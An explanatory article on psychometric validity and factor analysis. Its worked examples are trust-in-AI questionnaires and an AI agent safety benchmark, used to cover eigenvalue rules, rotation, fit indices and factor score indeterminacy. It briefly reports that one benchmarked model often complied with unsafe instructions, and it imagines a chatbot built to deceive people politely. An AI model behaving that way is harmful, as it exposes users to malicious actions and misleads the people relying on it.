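# Validity of composite indices built by factor analysis: trust, trustworthiness and AI safety scores

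## What is a composite index of trust, and when is it valid?

A composite index is one number computed from several observed measures, usually as their mean or a weighted sum. Researchers use one when they cannot directly observe what they want to measure. For example, nobody can observe intelligence directly, so a tester adds up the answers to many questions and calls the result an IQ. Trust, trustworthiness and safety cannot be observed directly either, and they are harder to measure. A composite's name is a claim about what it measures, and that claim can be false even when the arithmetic is correct. Psychologists have worked on how to check such claims since the 1950s, mostly for tests that people take. AI researchers now publish composites too, some of them under the same names.

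In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people in the United States short videos of AI systems at work. After each video, the viewers filled in the Trust between People and Automation scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000), the questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. Seven of its twelve statements concern trust, such as "I am confident in the AI". Viewers rated each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and a person's trust score is the mean of the seven trust ratings. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 4, 6, 4, 5 and 3 give a score of 32/7, or 4.57. The average score was also 4.57 among viewers of a chatbot that answered simple questions correctly, and 2.00 among viewers of a chatbot that gave answers such as that the sky is brown.

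The other number is the Composite Trust Score from *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. Each model gets a score between 0 and 100, averaged over nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.1, GPT-5 80.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22.6.

A construct is the unobserved attribute that a score is named after. An item is a single survey question or test prompt. A component is any observed input to a composite, whether an item, a benchmark score or a sub-score. The seven answers are the components of the questionnaire score, and the nine task results are the components of each model's average.

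Arguments about composites also rely on two statistics, variance and correlation. Variance measures how widely scores spread and is the average of their squared distances from the mean. For viewers of the truthful chatbot, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 1.27, so the variance was about 1.61. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) to 1 (both rise exactly together). Across all the videos, the trust score correlated at 0.85 with a second questionnaire about trust in the particular situation, so people who scored high on one mostly scored high on the other.

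When the answers to many items correlate, something unobserved may be moving them all up or down together. Statisticians call this a latent variable, or factor, and use factor analysis to infer it from the correlations. Other composites need no common cause, because their components together make up the construct, as rent, food and fuel make up the cost of living.

### Trust, perceived trustworthiness and trustworthiness

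In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean a person's attitude towards someone she relies on or the merits of that party. Research needs three terms. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to rely on another party under risk. Trustworthiness is a property of the other party, whether or not anyone perceives it. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of that property. The 4.57 is based on people's feelings and judgements, while the 95.1 is based on a model's behaviour.

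*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used definition of trust, which is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that he will do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control him. Vulnerability to another person distinguishes trust from cooperation, predictability and other kinds of risk-taking. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she doesn't trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. She runs little risk, so her cooperation isn't evidence of trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction and are therefore unwilling to make themselves vulnerable by bringing him any. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather, but this isn't trust because he isn't relying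 on another person.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust, the willingness to be vulnerable, from the act of taking a risk. A person can be willing without having risked anything, and in their model she takes the risk if her trust exceeds the danger she sees in the situation. They considered trust the hardest part of the model to measure. They rejected behaviour as a measure because it has other causes, and concluded that a survey has to ask about the willingness directly.

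Earlier authors had proposed anywhere from one to ten characteristics that lead one party to trust another, and Mayer and colleagues reduced these to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst to do technical work but not to make first contact with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do her good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is her perception that the other party adheres to principles she finds acceptable. The three can vary separately. For example, a junior employee may think a senior manager is brilliant and honest but not confide a mistake to him because she sees no sign that he cares what happens to her.

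Mayer and colleagues argue that a perceived lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust, but they don't say how low each can fall before it does. Anyone who takes a simple average of the three ratings assumes an answer, because each extra point for ability then makes up for a point lost on integrity.

All three grounds in the model are perceptions. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) observe in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* that the model therefore covers how a person's judgement leads to her trust, but leaves out how the other party's real qualities lead to her judgement. Nobody can inspect trustworthiness directly, they argue, so people infer it from cues such as a published accuracy figure, the look of an interface or a colleague's recommendation. Some cues are worthless. For example, people tend to trust a system more if it has a humanlike manner, which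 designers can give to any system, whatever its capabilities. The paper cites studies in which people failed to recognise that systems were trustworthy, and others in which people thought well of systems that did not deserve it.

They add that whether a system is trustworthy depends on the standards and circumstances of the person relying on it, which complicates any single score. If the standard is that a diagnostic system should do better than its user would alone, a novice might find 85 per cent accuracy sufficient while an expert would need 95. Or suppose that two patients, one with light skin and one with dark, both require a system to classify melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90 per cent accuracy. If it reaches 95 per cent on light skin and 80 on dark, it meets the standard only for the first patient. Trustworthiness is still not a matter of opinion, because each patient could be mistaken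 about whether the system is good enough for her. But a trustworthiness score is incomplete without a stated user and task.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004) extended this approach to machines in *Trust in automation*. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

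Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and leads to misuse. For example, when an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust, in Lee and See's sense, falls short of the capabilities and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

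Later authors have used the term for other comparisons. Wischnewski et al. (2023) describe calibrated trust as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness, and Schlicker and colleagues found the term also used to mean accepting a system's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. A person can meet one definition and fail another. For example, someone who knows a system's error rate may still accept a wrong answer because she has no time to check it.

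Under any definition that compares a state of mind with a system, assessing calibration requires separate measurements of trust and trustworthiness. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its trustworthiness warrants. A researcher who uses users' trust as the measure of trustworthiness cannot detect overtrust, because she has made the two equal by definition. A developer whose model gains ten points on a test also cannot conclude that users trust it more, since they may not have heard of the test or may care about something else. Perceived trustworthiness is not a substitute for trust either, because two people with the same opinion of a system can differ in how readily they trust anything, a stable trait that Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust.

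### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that is not random measurement error. If a group's scores have a variance of 2.0, and 0.4 of that comes from chance (careless answers, lucky guesses), the reliability is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. Researchers estimate reliability by checking whether the items agree with each other, or whether the same people get similar scores when they are tested again. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

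A score can be reliable without being valid. If you measure the height of a hundred adults twice with a steel tape, the two sets of numbers will agree almost perfectly, but they are worthless as a measure of honesty. In 1967 the psychologist Julian Rotter published a scale of interpersonal trust, for which Lee and See report an internal consistency (agreement among the items) of 0.76 and a test-retest reliability of 0.56 over seven months. The scale evidently measures something fairly lasting. But Mayer and colleagues point out that its statements, such as "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises", concern people in general. The score may therefore be a good measure of propensity to trust, but a firm would be wrong to treat it as a measure of an employee's trust in her own supervisor, and making the scale more reliable would not fix this.

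Validity is a property of an interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one interpretation but not another. For example, the AgentAudit results are fair evidence that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on those nine tasks by the framework's own rules, because only very large chance variation could produce the 72.5-point gap. Concluding that the same order would hold on other tasks requires some reason to think the nine are typical.

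Calling an index a measure of trustworthiness requires still more justification. *AgentAudit* reports that the weaker models failed in different ways. Sarvam 105B, which scored 57.6, failed most often by complying with unsafe instructions, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low mainly because it made errors in using its tools. If the scores are read as a ranking of trustworthiness, Sarvam 105B is well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a hospital worried about sabotage might reasonably prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes mistakes with its tools, to a model that carries out malicious requests.

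*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) starts from the related problem that a benchmark score can be accurate about a run but misleading about the agent. It cites work in which single-run scores shifted by several points through chance alone, and proposes auditing the records that benchmarks already save. Its title uses "trust" in yet another sense, to mean trust in the recorded score.

The gap between 4.57 and 2.00 is strong evidence that the questionnaire score responds to what viewers saw, but it is less certain that the score measures trust. Schlicker and colleagues sort the scale's statements by construct. They assign "The system has integrity" to trustworthiness, "I can trust the system" to trust, and "I am familiar with the system" to neither. The viewers also had nothing at stake, and they rated the risk in the truthful chatbot's video at about 8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Rating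 a recorded conversation about mice and elephants is therefore a weak test of willingness to be vulnerable. The low stakes do not disqualify the answers, however, because Mayer and colleagues allow that people can trust before they have risked anything.

### From a definition to an interpretation

Building or checking a composite involves five steps: defining the construct, choosing the components, combining them, testing the result and interpreting it. The order matters because a mistake in one step carries into the later steps.

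A definition has to specify whose attribute the score describes and in relation to what. Mayer and colleagues point out that the question "Do you trust them?" can't be answered without specifying what the other party is to be trusted to do. The components should then cover the definition and exclude anything outside it. The familiarity statement, for example, was included even though it falls outside the definition. Combining the components requires weights, which may come from factor analysis or from somebody's judgement. Using a plain mean is also a choice of weights, because it weights every component equally.

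Testers first check whether the score is reliable, then whether it relates to other measures as the definition implies. Without a definition, they have no expectations to check, so good statistics cannot make up for a missing definition. A composite is ad hoc if its makers chose the components and weights without stating a definition, or without testing how well those choices fit the definition, though it may still predict something useful.

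The last step is to say what the number means, within the limits of the evidence. For the two scores above, that evidence is five models' results on nine tasks and American viewers' responses to a few staged videos.

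## How does factor analysis turn many answers into one score?

Researchers who build a questionnaire use factor analysis to decide which items to keep and how many scores to report. They write a pool of items, collect answers and compute the correlations between items. They then choose the number of factors, estimate the loadings and rotate the factors. Finally, they drop some items, refit the model on new answers and compute each person's score. Software does the arithmetic, but at nearly every step the analyst must choose among several defensible options.

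Two recent trust scales illustrate these choices. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-item index of people's trust in the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) presents a 27-item scale of trust in AI agents. Both were designed to separate cognitive trust, which comes from judging a system competent and reliable, from affective trust, which comes from an emotional bond with it.

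### Items, answers and correlations

A factor can only come from the items that researchers supply, so if no item is about integrity, no integrity factor can appear, however much the respondents care about integrity. De Duro and colleagues wrote eight statements, four meant to capture affective trust and four cognitive trust. Shang and colleagues collected 56 adjectives from earlier trust scales, removed synonyms and gave each remaining adjective an opposite, which left 33 pairs such as "unreliable–reliable". They took the adjectives only from models that already divided trust into a cognitive and an affective part. Both teams later found one cognitive and one affective factor. They had partly built that result into the items, although the answers could still have formed a single factor or grouped in some other way.

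In *Measurement*, a handbook chapter on building scales, Revelle and Garner recommend about 300 respondents. They found that recovering the factors in three existing data sets took between 200 and 400 people. Shang and colleagues had 151 people rate two imaginary scenarios each, which gave 302 sets of ratings, though two sets from the same person aren't independent. De Duro and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans and analysed the 521 who had used a language model.

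The analyst next computes the correlation between every pair of items. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation treats the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" as equal to the distance between "neutral" and "agree", which may be false. Sorting a continuous attitude into a few categories also weakens correlations. *Risky Business* (van der Eijk and Rose, 2015) cites a case in which a true correlation of 0.75 shrank to 0.25 when the answers had five categories. The shrinkage is worst when most people agree with one item and disagree with the other, so two items can look unrelated merely because one is easier to agree with. Analysts can instead use polychoric correlations, which estimate how the underlying attitudes correlate, assuming those attitudes are normally distributed.

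### The common factor model

The common factor model describes one person's answers with the equation

x = Λη + ε

Here x is the list of answers, η (eta) is the person's level on each factor, Λ (lambda) is the table of loadings, and ε (epsilon) is the part of each answer that the factors don't explain. A loading measures how strongly an item depends on a factor. The unexplained part comes from chance and from anything specific to the item, such as an odd word.

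With a single factor, the equation for item i is xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ. Suppose the answers and the factor have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the unexplained parts, ε, are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other. The correlation between items i and j is then the average of xᵢxⱼ. Multiplying out gives λᵢλⱼη² plus three terms that contain an ε. Those three terms average 0 and η² averages 1, so the correlation is λᵢλⱼ, the product of the two items' loadings.

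For example, suppose that a bank asks customers how far they agree with four statements about their financial adviser:

1. "I would let her manage my savings" (loading 0.8)
2. "I would act on her advice without checking it" (0.7)
3. "I would let her choose my pension plan" (0.6)
4. "I would tell her about money mistakes I am ashamed of" (0.5)

The savings and advice items should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the same multiplication gives the other five correlations.

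| | Savings | Advice | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.56 | | |
| Pension | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Mistakes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In practice the bank would see only the correlations and would have to calculate the loadings from them. It could multiply the savings item's correlations with advice and pension, then divide by the correlation between advice and pension. This gives (λ₁λ₂)(λ₁λ₃)/(λ₂λ₃), which simplifies to λ₁². Here λ₁² is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so λ₁ is 0.8. Dividing the savings item's correlations by 0.8 gives the other loadings: 0.56/0.8 = 0.7, 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and 0.40/0.8 = 0.5.

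The model can be tested because it can fail to fit the correlations. Calculating the squared savings loading from pension and mistakes instead gives 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30, which is again 0.64. If pension and mistakes had correlated at 0.50, the result would have been 0.38, and no single set of loadings would have fitted the whole table. Four items have six correlations but only four loadings, which leaves two checks on the model. Three items have three correlations and three loadings, which leaves no checks, so a single factor will fit almost any three positively correlated items perfectly.

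The square of a loading is the share of an item's variance that comes from the factor, which is 64 per cent for the savings item and 25 per cent for the mistakes item. In real samples, no set of loadings matches the correlations exactly, so software searches for the set that comes closest.

This arithmetic does not depend on the wording of the statements. Four statements about how much customers like their adviser could produce the same table and loadings, so the calculation cannot show that the factor is trust, or even that it is a real attribute of people.

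### Choosing the number of factors

Most rules for choosing the number of factors start from the eigenvalues of the correlation table. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the four answers can have when the squares of the weights sum to 1. The second is the largest variance that another such sum can have if it is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For the adviser items, the eigenvalues are 2.27, 0.72, 0.59 and 0.43. They sum to 4, the number of items.

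The most common rule for choosing the number of factors, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep one factor for each eigenvalue above 1, because a weighted total with an eigenvalue above 1 has more variance than a single item. The rule gives the right answer for the adviser items. But eigenvalues average exactly 1 in any data, so some will exceed 1 by chance. With 20 unrelated questions, nearly half the eigenvalues would be above 1, and an analyst who followed the rule would keep several factors where none exist. Revelle and Garner write that there is no agreed method for choosing the number of factors, and call the Kaiser criterion "probably the worst answer".

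Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed deciding how many factors to keep by comparing the real data with random data, a method now called parallel analysis. A computer generates many random data sets with the same number of items and respondents as the real one. The analyst keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the average first eigenvalue of the random data sets or, for a stricter test, larger than their 95th percentile. The analyst then compares the second eigenvalues in the same way, and so on, stopping at the first factor that fails.

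The Kaiser criterion and parallel analysis can give different numbers of factors for the same answers. *Patients’ confidence in treatment decisions for early stage non-small cell lung cancer* reports eigenvalues of 7.91 and 1.02 for 11 items, so the Kaiser criterion would keep both factors. But the second factor explained only 6.78 per cent of the variance, compared with 18.28 per cent in random data, so parallel analysis strongly supported keeping one.

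In a large sample, even a small factor can exceed the threshold expected by chance. *Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale* reports eigenvalues of 14.97, 1.51, 0.57 and 0.36, against random thresholds of 0.40, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.23. The thresholds are below 1 because this version of the method excludes the variance unique to each item. All four factors exceeded their thresholds, although the fourth eigenvalue was about a fortieth of the first. A factor that small may be real without justifying a separate score.

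van der Eijk and Rose tested the rules on 2,400 simulated data sets of five-point answers, each of which they had generated from one factor. The Kaiser criterion often led to too many factors. Parallel analysis did so less often, but the risk was still high with Pearson correlations or with more than eight items. Polychoric correlations reduced the risk without removing it.

Parallel analysis also compares the second eigenvalue with data that contain no factors, but if the first factor is real, the comparison should be with data that contain one factor. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes this objection and a revised procedure. The error can also go the other way, since a very strong factor can hide weaker ones, according to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026).

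Two items that ask almost the same question can create an extra factor. Suppose the bank adds a fifth statement, "I would tell her about embarrassing financial decisions", which rewords the mistakes item. It correlates with the savings, advice and pension items exactly as the mistakes item does, but people answer it and the mistakes item almost identically, so those two correlate at 0.80. If both had loadings of 0.5 on a single factor, they would correlate at only 0.25. The second eigenvalue rises from 0.72 to 1.03, and the Kaiser criterion now gives two factors. In a very large sample, parallel analysis would also give two, because the eigenvalues of random data get closer to 1 as the sample grows. The bank might then mistakenly announce that trust in advisers has a "disclosure dimension".

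When the rules disagree about the number of factors, analysts often fall back on theory. De Duro and colleagues got two factors from parallel analysis, while two other criteria gave one. They concluded that the data alone did not settle the number. They chose two because earlier work in psychology had distinguished cognitive from affective trust, and because they had written the items with that distinction in mind. Those are legitimate reasons to choose a model, but the choice is then not new evidence for the distinction. Such disagreement is common. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for factor-analysing the wording of items instead of people's answers, applies five rules to one questionnaire. Two of them give five factors, two give six and one gives two.

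### Factors and principal components

After choosing the number of factors, the analyst estimates the loadings, a step called extraction. Many studies use principal component analysis (PCA) for this step and call it factor analysis. PCA's components are the weighted totals described above, which summarize the answers and include the variance unique to each item. Factor analysis treats factors as supposed causes of the answers and requires them to explain only the variance that the items share.

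For the adviser items, the loadings on the first component are 0.83, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.65, all higher than the true loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The loading for the mistakes item is the most inflated, because most of that item's variance is not shared with the other items and PCA counts it anyway. The component loadings also reproduce the correlations badly. For pension and mistakes, they imply a correlation of 0.47 (0.73 times 0.65), but the actual correlation is 0.30. The component accounts for 57 per cent of the variance, whereas the factor accounts for 43.5 per cent.

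In many data sets, using principal component analysis (PCA) instead of factor analysis has little effect on which items group together. Revelle and Garner analysed people's reports of ten household tasks both ways. Shovelling snow had a loading of 0.61 on its factor and 0.70 on its component, but both methods sorted the tasks into the same two groups of five. They add that the results converge as the number of items grows. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* also describes the results as often similar in practice. The choice of method matters more for short scales. It also matters for anyone who wants to infer a common cause, because PCA will produce a first component from any set of items, even unrelated ones.

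Software defaults help to explain the confusion. In SPSS, a statistics program widely used in the social sciences, the command for both PCA and factor analysis is named FACTOR. According to IBM's *Overview (FACTOR command)*, an analyst who lists her variables and specifies nothing else gets principal components with a varimax rotation, and IBM's *FACTOR* gives the default minimum eigenvalue as 1. So she has run PCA with the Kaiser criterion without choosing either. *Dimensionality of the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index*, a review of research on one sleep questionnaire, found 18 studies that used PCA, 15 that used the Kaiser criterion, and few that justified their methods. *Self-handicapping strategies in educational context* describes a scale that researchers first analysed with PCA and later reanalysed with factor analysis, partly because they thought PCA might have grouped the items in ways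 that didn't match their theory.

### Rotation

With two or more factors, many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. Changing from one set to another is called rotation. Suppose items A and B concern an AI system's competence and items C and D concern its warmth. Items in the same pair correlate at 0.53, and items from different pairs correlate at 0.45. Each row of the following table describes those correlations exactly.

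| Solution | Loadings of A and B | Loadings of C and D | Correlation between the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.70 and −0.20 | 0 |
| Orthogonal rotation | 0.64 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.64 | 0 |
| Oblique rotation | 0.73 and 0 | 0 and 0.73 | 0.85 |

The unrotated solution has a general factor behind all four items and a weak contrast between competence and warmth, while the oblique solution has two closely related factors. Analysts can't use the answers to choose between these descriptions, because both imply the same correlations. They usually prefer simple structure, in which each item loads highly on one factor and near zero on the others, because it is easier to interpret.

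An orthogonal rotation, such as varimax, keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation, such as oblimin, lets them correlate. Oblique rotation makes more sense for trust, because people who consider a system competent also tend to feel warmly towards it. After oblique rotation, the cognitive and affective factors correlated at 0.77 in De Duro and colleagues' data and at 0.78 in Shang and colleagues'. The choice of rotation can also change which items an analyst keeps. If she discards every item with a loading of 0.3 or more on both factors, she will discard all four items in the table after the orthogonal rotation and none after the oblique one.

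### Dropping items

Researchers then drop items that have low loadings or that load on several factors. The cut-offs are conventions and vary between studies. *Graph-Guided Bayesian Factor Analysis* (2026) compares its method with standard pipelines that keep loadings of 0.30 or more. Shang and colleagues kept an item only if its main loading was above 0.40 and at least twice its loading on the other factor, which had to be below 0.30.

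These rules make a scale more uniform, but they can also change what it covers. If the bank drops the mistakes item for its low loading, the average correlation among the remaining items rises from 0.42 to 0.49. The scale looks better, but with no item about confiding in the adviser, it measures only people's willingness to hand her financial decisions. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, confiding a shameful mistake is as much a form of vulnerability as handing over savings. The mistakes item had a low loading because the other three items all concerned decisions. If three items had been about confiding and one about savings, the savings item might have been dropped instead.

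Shang and colleagues' rules removed six of the 33 pairs, including "malicious–benevolent", "harmful–well-intentioned" and "insincere–sincere". These are close to the centre of what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. Judgements of good intentions plausibly bear on both cognitive and affective trust, and the rules penalise pairs that bear on both. The affective scale keeps "self-serving–altruistic" and "ignoring–caring", but most of its nine pairs describe manner, such as "rude–cordial" and "impatient–patient", so a chatbot designed to deceive people politely could score well on it.

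De Duro and colleagues dropped the item that language models perform tasks "mostly with competence and precision, without hallucinations" (hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact). The item loaded 0.40 on one factor and 0.43 on the other. They argue that it was redundant because the remaining items on the cognitive factor carry the same information. But loading about equally on two factors shows that an item is ambiguous between them, not that it duplicates other items, and their earlier check for redundant pairs had found none. The dropped item was also the most direct question about whether users believe what chatbots tell them. The remaining cognitive items cover relying on language models at work, keeping the last word, and trusting models over people.

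The order in which researchers remove items can also matter. De Duro and colleagues found three items with loadings above 0.3 on both factors. They removed one, ran the analysis again, removed another and kept the third. Each removal changes the loadings of the remaining items, so removing a different item first might have led to a different index.

### Refitting the model on new answers

The method described so far is exploratory factor analysis, in which the software estimates a loading for every item on every factor. An analyst who tries several numbers of factors and drops items that fit badly will partly fit her model to chance patterns in her sample. She therefore needs new answers and a stricter method, confirmatory factor analysis. She specifies in advance which items belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero, and tests how well this restricted model reproduces the correlations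 between items.

The test starts from a statistic called chi-square (χ²), which grows with the gap between the observed and the predicted correlations and with the number of respondents. If the model is exactly right, χ² should on average equal the model's degrees of freedom (df), the number of spare checks. The four-item model had two. Large samples give significant χ² values even for tiny errors, so researchers also report fit indices. Two common ones are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

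RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × N)]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of respondents, and χ²₀ and df₀ are the χ² and df of a baseline model in which no items correlate. If χ² is smaller than df, χ² − df is set to zero. RMSEA measures the misfit per degree of freedom and respondent, and CFI is the proportion of the baseline's misfit that the model removes. By common convention, an RMSEA of 0.06 or less and a CFI of 0.95 or more indicate good fit.

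De Duro and colleagues fitted their two-factor model to a part of the sample not used in the exploratory analysis. The model had a χ² of 13.0 on 8 degrees of freedom, an RMSEA of 0.046 and a CFI of 0.995, which are well within the conventional limits for good fit. But the two factors correlated at 0.94, so the model can fit this well even if the factors are almost the same thing.

Shang and colleagues' results show how much fit indices depend on the method of estimation. With maximum likelihood, the standard method, their model had a χ² of 1,506.2 on 494 degrees of freedom, against a baseline of 13,132.5 on 528. Subtracting the degrees of freedom leaves an excess misfit of 1,012.2 for the model and 12,604.5 for the baseline, which gives a CFI of 0.920. The RMSEA was 0.082. Both figures miss the usual cut-offs. When the same model was fitted to the same items with a method intended for ordered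 answer categories, χ² fell to 250.9, which is below 494, so the RMSEA became 0.000 and the CFI 1.000. Shang and colleagues prefer the second result because their answers were ordered categories, which is a sound reason for choosing the estimator. But the usual cut-offs come from simulations with maximum likelihood, so passing them with another estimator is weaker evidence of good fit than it appears.

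It is also unclear from the published figures which answers the test used. The degrees of freedom, 494 and 528, match a model of all 33 pairs, whereas the 27 that Shang and colleagues kept would give 323 and 351. The RMSEA implies a sample of between 301 and 308. The paper presents the test as part of a validation study with 88 sets of ratings, but the original survey had 302. The confirmatory model therefore seems to have been fitted to the same answers that had suggested the two factors. If so, the test provides little independent confirmation. Shang and colleagues also report that the model fits significantly better than the baseline, but a baseline with 528 degrees of freedom is a model in which the items are uncorrelated. Fitting better than that shows that the items are related, but not that two factors are better than one.

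The cut-offs can also lead analysts to find too many factors. In van der Eijk and Rose's simulated data, one factor had generated all the answers, but statistical tests of fit rejected the one-factor model in the overwhelming majority of cases. An analyst who kept adding factors until the fit was acceptable would have ended up with factors that did not exist.

### Names and scores

Researchers have to name the factors before anyone can use the scores. De Duro and colleagues named their affective factor "closeness with LLMs". It has three items: feeling dismay without language models, sharing concerns about one's wellbeing with them, and investing plenty of time in writing better prompts. "Dependence" or "involvement" would fit those items about as well, and neither means trust.

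The simplest score is the sum or mean of the items. The alternative is a factor score, which estimates each person's level on the factor and gives more weight to items with high loadings. For the adviser items, the weights that give the most accurate estimate are 0.48, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.14. Suppose one customer is one standard deviation above average on savings and advice, another is one standard deviation above average on pension and mistakes, and each is average on the other two items. Their sums are equal, but their factor scores are 0.78 and 0.35.

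The choice of score matters much less across all customers. The factor score correlates with the factor at 0.89 and the plain sum at 0.87, and the two scores correlate at 0.98. Revelle and Garner recommend simple scores because factor weights come from one sample and may not suit another. They prefer the mean to the sum because a mean stays on the scale of the original answers.

No weighting of the answers can recover the factor exactly, a problem known as factor score indeterminacy. The adviser model has five unknowns for each customer (her level on the factor and four unexplained parts) but only four answers. The best factor score captures 78 per cent of the factor's variance. The other 22 per cent is unrelated to the answers, so they can't determine it. From any set of factor levels that satisfies the model, a second set can be made by keeping the part that the answers determine and reversing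 the sign of the rest. The second set fits equally well, with the same loadings and the same answers. The two sets correlate at only about 0.57 (0.78 − 0.22, before rounding), so a customer could rank high in one and in the middle of the other.

Adding items reduces the problem if they aren't rewordings of the old ones. With eight items, two at each of the original loadings, the lowest possible correlation between two such sets rises from 0.57 to 0.76.

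## Does finding a factor show that trust is one thing?

A bank that finds one factor behind its four adviser items will probably name it trust. That name implies that customers differ in a single attribute and that those differences lead them to answer as they do. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise and fall. The adviser scale would fail the first condition if customers had no single attribute of trust, and the second if they had one but answered out of politeness.

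So far, validity has meant the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation, which is close to measurement theorist Michael Kane's view. On Borsboom and colleagues' definition, a test is either valid or not, and evidence only helps people find out which. The difference matters less in practice, because anyone who reads the score as a customer's level of trust needs evidence that trust exists as an attribute and that differences in it cause differences in the score. Borsboom and colleagues would look for this evidence in the process that leads from the attribute to the score, rather than in correlations with other attributes.

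A good one-factor fit is weak evidence for either condition. The correlations match what a single common cause would produce, but other arrangements produce them too.

### Correlations without a single cause

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson described one such arrangement in 1916, as an alternative to the theory that a general ability explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Revelle's *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* summarises Thomson's idea that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of features.

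Suppose that 10,000 small, unrelated things affect customers' answers, such as whether the adviser once returned a call late or how a customer feels about paperwork. Each of these things has a variance of 1, and each answer is the sum of a random selection of them. The savings item draws on 6,400 of them, a share of 0.64. The shares for the advice, pension and mistakes items are 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25.

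In general, if there are N elements and item i draws on a share pᵢ, the answers to item i have a variance of pᵢN, because the variances of independent elements add up. Items i and j have about pᵢpⱼN elements in common. Only those elements make the two answers vary together, so the covariance (the correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations) is also pᵢpⱼN. The correlation is therefore

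r = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

For savings and advice, the correlation is √(0.64 × 0.49), or 0.56. The square roots of the four shares are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These equal the loadings in the factor model, so Thomson's model reproduces all six correlations in the bank's table. About 282 of the 10,000 elements happen to affect all four items, but they would contribute only 0.05 of the 0.56 correlation between savings and advice.

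The total of all 10,000 elements correlates with the four items at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, exactly as the factor does. The bank could call this total "trust", but the name would refer to a sum rather than a cause. Revelle gives the example of nineteen body measurements from the United States Air Force, which also have a general factor. He calls it "bigness", but being big does not cause a person to have long arms. Good nutrition may well make the whole body grow, but the factor analysis is not evidence of that.

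Thomson's model assumes that items draw on the elements at random. Items on related subjects would probably share more elements than chance predicts, which would produce extra factors. A clean one-factor fit therefore rules out some patterns of overlap, but not the general idea that items correlate because they share elements.

In network models, items correlate because they affect one another directly. Cramer and colleagues (2012) give an example in the subtitle of a paper on personality: "You can't like parties if you don't like people". At the bank, a customer who becomes willing to hand over her savings might therefore stop checking the adviser's advice, and then become more willing to let the adviser choose a pension. Suppose that a rise of one standard deviation on the savings item directly raises advice by 0.56 standard deviations, pension by 0.36 and mistakes by 0.26. The same rise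 on advice directly raises pension by 0.22 and mistakes by 0.16, and the same rise on pension raises mistakes by 0.11. These effects again produce the same six correlations, to two decimal places.

This network has six effects for six correlations, so it could have fitted any table, whereas the factor model could have failed to fit. The bank therefore has some reason to prefer the factor model as the simpler explanation, but not to prefer it to Thomson's model, which uses just as few numbers.

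### Two factors that look like one, and one that looks like two

VanderWeele, in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, also considers the possibility that there are two real factors and each affects the other. For example, analyses of questions about anxiety and depression suggest a single factor, but there is considerable evidence that each leads to the other. As the two affect each other, people's levels of them converge. In simulations, after relatively few steps, answers collected at a single time were no longer enough to tell the two factors apart.

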